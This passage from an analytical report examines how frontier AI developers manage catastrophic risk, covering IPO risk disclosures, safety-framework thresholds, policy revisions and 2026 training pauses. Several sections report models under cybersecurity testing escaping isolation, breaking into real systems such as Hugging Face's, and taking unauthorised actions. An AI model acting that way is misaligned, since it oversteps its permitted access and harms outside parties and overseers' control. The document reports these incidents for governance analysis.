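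Anthropic's possible value gives a sense of how large that remainder could be. Media reports before the sale put it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Even if the company were worth $2 trillion, a catastrophe that caused $5 trillion in damage could cost its owners at most two-fifths of that amount.

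Victims would probably recover much less than $2 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand, less than 3% of the damage in that example. The company could try to raise more by selling new shares, but the share price would probably collapse after such a disaster. Victims might also have to compete with lenders and suppliers for whatever was left.

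Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than a catastrophe would cause. This does not show how much cover the market could provide for a catastrophe, because the gap may have come from the terms of the policies. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others for certain losses without limit.

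Insurers are limiting their exposure to AI. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some insurers now sell separate AI policies, but certain policies exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. This is a serious limitation for frontier models, since Anthropic says developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

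All this weakens the case for compulsory insurance, because private insurers could not pay a claim of several trillion dollars even if the law required developers to buy a policy.

### Risk disclosures by other companies

A prospectus from one developer may not be typical. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies across five years. Companies listed on US stock exchanges file these reports with the SEC on Form 10-K. The researchers used keywords to find passages on AI risk.

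The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and companies increasingly wrote about cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI. Many disclosures were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk. The researchers found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities, the subject of most frontier safety frameworks.

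That result supports only limited conclusions, because most of the companies use AI but do not develop frontier models. A bank with a customer-service chatbot has good reason to warn about privacy or wrong answers, but little reason to discuss whether the chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies during those years and did not file annual reports of this kind.

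The study is better evidence of how businesses in general write about AI. They focus on risks that directly affect their own operations, namely lawsuits, competitors and security. Anthropic's prospectus covers much more, including larger dangers, but it still connects many of those dangers to the same sorts of business consequences.

### Why the wording does not reveal the risk register

Anthropic's warnings have two parts because the SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and to explain how each one affects the company or its securities. A warning about a pandemic, for example, must also explain what the pandemic would mean for the business.

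Two developers could publish identical risk factors even if they weigh catastrophes very differently, because both would have to explain to investors how a catastrophe could affect the business. One hypothetical developer scores catastrophes by how much the firm would lose and ranks them below service outages. Another counts every expected death, puts catastrophes at the top of its risk register and refuses to trade safety against revenue. An outsider could not tell the two companies apart from those risk factors.

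Companies' incentives can also distort the wording in either direction. Investors can sue a company for failing to disclose important risks, which encourages its lawyers to include even remote dangers. But the company is also trying to sell shares, which encourages it to sound normal. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and went through the prospectus closely, thinks the pressure to sound normal had a strong effect. He argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may give safety a higher priority internally than its prospectus suggests.

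Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. This is a reasonable criticism of what the law requires companies to publish, but a weaker one of Anthropic's risk management, because a document written for investors would focus on investors however the company managed its risks internally.

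The prospectus does provide some evidence about what happens inside Anthropic. The company has identified catastrophic risk at the level of the whole business, so the danger is known beyond its safety researchers. Some detailed safety findings also reached the people who wrote the document. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic discloses that four models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after an outside partner's configuration error left the models connected to the internet. It also admits that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models.

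These disclosures suggest that Anthropic's safety work has at least some connection to the rest of the company. They do not show whether the findings affect the company's budgets or release dates, or how staff rank the risk of a catastrophe against other risks.

To settle how developers score these risks, they would have to publish material from the risk process itself:

| Document | What it would show |
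|---|---|
| The impact scale used in the risk register | Whether harm to outsiders raises the score, and whether a million deaths score higher than a hundred |
| The register's entries for catastrophic AI risks | How likely the company thinks they are, where they rank, and whether it has chosen to reduce, transfer or accept them |
| Cost-benefit analyses for major safeguards and release delays | Whether the company counts harm prevented outside the firm as a benefit |
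| Risk reports to the board and the findings of internal audit | Whether directors see the danger to the public or only its cost to the business |

The cost-benefit analyses would be the most revealing, particularly for safeguards that cost the owners more than they could expect to save. A developer that regularly paid for such safeguards would have to be giving weight to something besides its own losses, regardless of what was in its register. Regularly rejecting them despite large expected benefits to the public would be strong evidence of dilution.

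Developers could reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. An independent assessor could read the full documents and publish the scoring method, the rank of each catastrophic risk and a summary of the spending decisions.

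## What does a separate framework with its own thresholds protect?

Counting harm to outsiders in the risk register would fix much of the dilution problem, but a large enough profit could still outweigh the danger. A separate safety framework can rule out a choice no matter how profitable it would be. That protection works only if the company can tell when it has reached a limit and doesn't then change the limit.

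### A limit instead of a trade-off

In a register, risk is one cost among many. If a decision earns V and adds L to the expected firm loss, the company goes ahead whenever V is larger than L. A threshold works as a constraint:

maximise V subject to risk ≤ τ

The company sets a risk limit, τ, in advance. It can choose the most profitable plan that keeps risk at or below τ, but no amount of profit justifies exceeding it.

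Suppose the invented developer from the earlier example has a new model ready, with the same 0.2% annual chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe and the same $500 billion limit on the owners' losses. Releasing it a quarter earlier would earn $1 billion, but it would also expose the public to the danger for three more months, adding 0.05 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe. The expected loss to the firm would rise by $0.25 billion and the expected harm to society by $2.5 billion.

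A manager who relies on the register would release the model, because the owners come out $0.75 billion ahead. Under a limit of 0.05% a year, the developer could not release it, because its annual risk is four times the limit. The developer would first have to find safeguards that cut the risk by three-quarters. Waiting three months without them would not be enough.

The limit also makes safeguards more valuable to the owners. Safeguards that cut the annual risk from 0.2% to 0.05% are worth $0.75 billion a year if the owners count only the firm's loss. Under the limit, the developer cannot sell the model without them, so having them ready a quarter sooner is worth about $0.94 billion, which is the quarter's revenue minus the remaining expected loss.

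Anthropic (2026) describes a similar effect from its Responsible Scaling Policy, writing that it wanted staff to treat important safeguards as requirements for launching a model. To meet one of the policy's standards, it built increasingly accurate classifiers to block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but it did activate the safeguards in May 2025.

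A limit can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the early release would bring $3 billion in benefits to people outside the company, perhaps through faster medical research. Society would gain $4 billion in total and lose an expected $2.5 billion, but the limit would still forbid the release.

The limit can also be too lax. At exactly 0.05% a year, the model still causes $2.5 billion of expected harm annually. Another safeguard, costing $1 billion a year, might halve that, preventing $1.25 billion of harm. The limit would not require this safeguard, and its benefit would appear in the register as only $0.125 billion.

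### The pressure to loosen a limit

The developer gives up $1 billion by waiting, and the larger that sum, the stronger the pressure to loosen the limit. Economists call the gain from slightly relaxing a constraint the constraint's shadow price. In the example, raising the limit from 0.05% to 0.2% would leave the owners $0.75 billion better off, even after subtracting their own expected losses. If the model became ten times as profitable, the danger to the public would be the same, but the company would give up ten times as much revenue by obeying the limit.

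Frontier developers have far larger sums at stake. Anthropic's prospectus discloses $900.9 billion in long-term payments, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, or about $1.4 billion a week. These payments give executives a strong reason to keep releasing new models, although the weekly figure does not measure the cost of a delay, because existing models would keep earning money in the meantime.

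### Specialists, public promises and early decisions

Defenders of separate frameworks also argue that specialists should judge these dangers. Few enterprise risk staff can tell whether a model would help someone make a virus more contagious. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's experts draft each risk assessment, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then make the final decision. They receive the experts' full reasoning, whereas a risk register might reduce it to a score.

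Outsiders can also check public commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October and compared its automated system with the results of bug bounties run between April and September.

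Anyone can check the date and the wording of the goal, but Anthropic made the comparison itself. Its policy also calls for a third party to review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the company's judgements were right.

With a framework, a company can also decide on safeguards before money is at stake. Agreement is easier when no one has spent a year building the model and no customers are waiting for it. An employee who later objects to a release can point to an existing rule.

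But rules written early can become outdated. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary. Instead, it began requiring a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This allowed better evidence but left more to decide at release, when commercial pressure is greatest.

### The current rules at three developers

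Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. For each one, the company separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
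| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | A similar argument that also covers well-funded groups |
| Having enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the company's monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
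| Fully automating or dramatically accelerating research, with AI research as the current test | Pursue ambitious security research, monitor all critical AI development, test the models' behaviour and publish findings for outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI systems themselves |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the right-hand column on its own. Several of its own plans involve research or reporting, which would not hold back a release.

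Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. This trade-off differs from a risk register based on the company's own losses, because Anthropic says it weighs costs and benefits "from the perspective of the world at large". A separate framework can therefore take harm to society into account even where it sets no absolute limit.

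The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list what changed.

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. The Preparedness Framework, with its "High" and "Critical" thresholds, remains the foundation of the company's approach, according to OpenAI (2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far below the threshold Alaga and colleagues set for a catastrophe.

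The newer framework sorts models into tiers. A Tier 2 model can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. For cyberattacks, Tier 3 includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Most of the tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, and OpenAI has not settled on tiers for harmful manipulation.

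Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI matches its safeguards to a model's abilities and planned release, and holds the model back until those safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI gives no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

Several OpenAI executives and its internal Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to this framework, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents important changes to a board committee "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days of the update. Anthropic's rule is somewhat stricter, because its board must approve every change and the company publishes the new text by the time it takes effect.

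The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe danger without safeguards. The company runs early-warning tests to check whether a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and reviews it before releasing the model. For some levels of AI research ability, the company also reviews large-scale internal use. Google expects to revise the framework as its understanding improves.

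### Why most thresholds measure ability

The limit in the worked example is a probability of catastrophe, whereas most of the three companies' thresholds are capability thresholds. The difference matters because the same capability can be more or less dangerous depending on who has access to it. A model that can design a cyberattack is a smaller threat if only 50 vetted security firms can use it than if 500 million people can, but it would cross the same capability threshold in both cases.

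The probability of harm depends on the model's ability, but also on how many people want to cause harm, whether the safeguards stop them, and whether their attack would succeed. Developers can test the model's ability much more directly than they can estimate the other factors. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

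Capability thresholds have also been hard to apply. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. Anthropic then supported a trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

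OpenAI also acknowledges that some of its tests can rule out a dangerous ability, but that a high score does not prove the model has it. It treats measured ability as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Both companies have responded to uncertainty by adding safeguards early, which is sensible when the safeguards are cheap but harder to do when they would delay a valuable product.

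### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would stop if it could not build those safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not weaken any already in place.

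The main reason Anthropic gives is that the total danger depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic adds that its thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that federal politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards. The research organisation RAND describes the highest of its five security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

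Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model fell short of a higher threshold, because declaring that the model had reached it could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The burden a limit imposes can therefore distort the company's measurements as well as the rule itself.

One of the old thresholds covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the danger of models pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold and the next one up with a single, higher threshold.

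The timing fits the theory that companies loosen limits as they approach them, but it does not prove motive. Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day.

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the rewrite. They warn that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would have been a believable warning to governments because it required a sacrifice from Anthropic. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would attract much less attention. They also argue that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

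Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's new system after studying the details. The Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the company must explain its decisions to proceed. They also think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

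Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, is more critical. He lists the abandoned commitments among the actions he thinks conflict with Anthropic's image as a cautious company. Amodei replied by listing cautious decisions that were costly, including strict biological filters and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

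Anthropic's choices broadly match the incentives in the worked example. It kept the safeguards it could already provide at reasonable cost and gave up promises that might have required a long delay. But it might have made the same choices if it were right that burdensome limits only work when everyone adopts them, so the choices alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Further changes to the thresholds

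Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and three of the revisions changed a threshold:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
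| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the AI research threshold again and limited guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees |

Version 3.4 clarifies how to measure acceleration. Under the revised definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would be without them but other sources of progress decline enough that the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which progress keeps accelerating.

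Anthropic's published reason for the change is coherent, but frequent revisions reduce the value of deciding in advance. An outsider checking whether the company kept its commitments must find out which definition applied at the time.

### Clauses about competitors

The old pledge always had exceptions. As Williams and Freund explain in a footnote, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

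Other developers have similar clauses. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

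The worked example shows when such a clause makes sense. Delaying the model by a quarter prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm from that model. If customers switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and its extra sales add $3 billion of expected harm, the delay leaves society $0.5 billion worse off. If the extra sales add only $1 billion, the delay still prevents a net $1.5 billion of expected harm. Whether the clause makes sense therefore depends on how many customers would switch and how dangerous the other model is, and a company that wants to release has an incentive to overestimate both.

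As one protection against this, Anthropic requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in its decision to proceed.

The current policy also commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them.

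Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, so the clause protects least when competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that situation, which may well be the most dangerous one.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold, Critical, to a model it wanted to sell. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

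On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. It restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses requests for advanced help with hacking.

The threshold did lead OpenAI to restrict its internal work as well as public access, as its framework requires at the Critical level. OpenAI did not have to keep Astra off the market once the safeguards were sufficient.

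OpenAI made the designation two days before the release, but it had been preparing since at least early August. A greater weakness is that OpenAI itself decided what counted as sufficient. A threshold of this kind can force a company to add safeguards without giving outsiders a way to confirm that the remaining risk is below any particular limit.

OpenAI went further with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, it halted the rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. By then it had also announced that it was pausing other training of its most capable models and their use with tools, the Associated Press reported.

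Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence of restraint than adding safeguards to one, because the company gives up or postpones the revenue. The decision to shelve this model shows that safety staff can influence a major release. It is weaker evidence that the company was following a rule fixed in advance, because the public explanation concerned the model's conduct and did not mention a capability threshold.

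Anthropic also used its discretion that summer. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped development altogether, according to Axios.

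### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The policy allows both conclusions, because the company can meet the threshold by either expecting or observing a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

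Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. A sharp threshold is difficult to apply when the estimate is this uncertain.

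Including expectations also helps because a benchmark can reveal faster progress only after the research that caused it has taken place, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. But outsiders then need to see the forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic withheld some of them from the public and did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

Crossing the threshold required the security research, monitoring and testing in Anthropic's own plan, but did not automatically stop anything. A leading company's commitment to delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers the leading US companies often only a few months apart, so this condition would be hard to meet.

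On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before this training begins, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

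This is evidence that commercial pressure does not always loosen limits. Six weeks is a substantial delay if competitors are only a few months behind. But the delay came while Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR finding reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company can postpone one training run and still move faster overall.

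Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers should slow down but that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts this without arguing for it. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that it encourages others to race by competing at the frontier.

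Amodei describes Anthropic's new measures as voluntary first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. If the company wrote the higher training standards into its policy, with a clear test for each, outsiders could check in January whether it had met them before training began.

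## What goes wrong when the safety framework stands apart?

A safety team can set a strict limit, but other departments handle much of the work of keeping to it. For example, a developer's framework might require a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Engineers have to switch the filter on wherever people use the model, purchasing staff choose which contractors get access, and the finance department decides how many people check that the filter works.

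The main objection to full separation is siloing, in which a safety process is cut off from the budgets, controls, audit and reporting of the rest of the company. The term covers several failures that happen in different ways.

### How separation can cause failures

A separate safety framework covers a short list of dangers. If a model turns out to have a harmful ability that isn't on the list, no threshold applies and no executive has a duty to respond. Adding a danger to the list can require the board to approve a policy change. In a company-wide process, any team can add a risk to the register, and each risk must have an owner.

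Anthropic's policy, for example, has no threshold for hacking ability. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's second Risk Report has no chapter or rating for hacking either, even though hacking led to more of the report's changes than any other subject did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic's released models do have filters against hacking requests, but its policy did not set in advance what a given level of hacking ability would require.

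Safeguards can also fail in departments that the framework does not mention. The safety team may test a filter on the public product and correctly report that it works. If another department gives contractors access to the same model through a system without the filter, the company is exposed even though the report is accurate about the product.

Budgets cause a slower problem, because a framework can require a check without providing the staff to carry it out. The check then falls behind as the business grows. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening with training environments, the practice tasks in which models learn. By spring 2026, the company's teams were producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, and during that time it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it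 was using. Anthropic eventually prioritized the work, but flawed tasks had already entered training.

Internal auditors normally plan their work around the company's main risks and the controls on them. If that plan omits the safety framework's controls, the only people who check them may be the people who designed them. Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, check a draft of its August report against internal records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model's review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. Publishing it was unusually open, but a model that the company built and controls is not an independent auditor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so.

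Finally, the board may receive two reports with no common scale. Suppose the directors of the invented developer read in one report that service outages cost an expected $2 billion a year, and in the other that the risk of a catastrophe has risen from "very low" to "low". They cannot tell from this whether to move $1 billion from backup data centres to safeguards.

Anthropic made this change in August to its rating for harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. Converting such a rating into a business loss would make the two reports comparable, but it would also bring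 back dilution.

### How twelve frameworks score against 65 criteria

The most detailed evidence on what frameworks leave out comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR counted, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states, in numbers or in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

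A framework gets 0% on a criterion that it doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency. The criteria fall into four groups, each counting for a quarter of the overall score. The "peer ceiling" is the score a framework would get if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion.

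| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. Eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less.

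Several of the lowest scores are in areas where the siloing argument predicts failure. No company commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and all score 10% or less on this point. Most monitor two to four areas of danger, usually without explaining why they left others out. Cohere is an exception. It says it excludes AI systems that act autonomously because it considers the research on them too immature.

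On governance, seven companies score 0% for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk is also 0%, although Anthropic gets 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

Other weaknesses have little to do with siloing. Every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, because the frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues also look for key control indicators, measurable signs that a safeguard works well enough. They want each warning level for a danger to be matched to a level that the safeguards must reach. But companies often promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, and for loss of control over AI systems they mostly describe open research.

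### How much the scores depend on the yardstick

The criteria come from an earlier proposal for frontier AI risk management by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also co-wrote the assessment, so a low score partly means a company did not follow SaferAI's model of good practice. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

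No company reaches 50% in any of the four groups, so no set of weights could lift one to 50% overall. Different weights could change the ranking, though. If only risk analysis counted, OpenAI and Meta would lead, and Anthropic would fall well behind them. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind overall, 21% against 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to their focus on written commitments, since the other assessments also count published research and model documentation.

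That focus is the biggest limitation of the siloing argument. Google DeepMind scores 12% on governance and Meta 15%, yet both belong to large listed companies with audit committees. The scores would be the same whether those companies' auditors never look at frontier safety or review it under a company-wide policy that the framework doesn't mention. A company can also do less than its framework promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation, although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

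The scores are therefore good evidence that most frameworks do not commit internal auditors to checking them, but weak evidence about whether auditors do so anyway. The scores are also ageing, since SaferAI's current edition assesses Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before the February 2026 rewrite. The current edition is hard to compare with the first, from 2024, which counted all of a company's public documents.

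### What frameworks and standards each leave out

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, is a second comparison, this one without scores. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards, including ISO 31000, Guide 51 and a standard for medical devices.

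They found that the frameworks often leave basic matters implicit. A framework may not define risk, explain why a threshold is set where it is, or show how to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from a test result. Suppose one model crosses a company's threshold for biological weapons and another crosses its threshold for cyberattacks. Without those estimates, nobody can say which is the greater danger, so the board's problem with two incompatible reports begins within the framework itself.

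Standards also call for top management to take ultimate responsibility for risk and to provide enough resources across the company. Most of the five frameworks name the people who decide, but are vague about resources or do not mention them. This gap in the documents is another example of the budget failure.

The standards also have gaps. Unlike some safety frameworks, ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. The standards rarely include testing by outside organisations. They are also abstract, were designed before general-purpose AI, and are reviewed only about every five years, far less often than Anthropic revises its policy. A company that replaced its framework with ISO 31000 would have a clearer definition of risk but no capability thresholds.

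Ziosi and colleagues conclude that each side should borrow from the other. Their agreement with the 65-criteria assessment is not fully independent, because three of them, including Campos, work at SaferAI.

### When models under test broke into real systems

A series of incidents in 2026 shows how ordinary operations and safety work interacted in practice, as opposed to what companies promise in their documents, although most of the detail comes from the companies' own reviews.

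In July, several OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had already noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

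According to the siloing argument, the people who saw the warning in May had no clear way to reach the people who could judge its importance. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) notes OpenAI's admission in its report that nobody escalated the significance of what the team had seen. The argument fits the June alert less well, because the staff on call considered stopping the test and decided against it. That looks like a mistake of judgement by people who had the authority to act.

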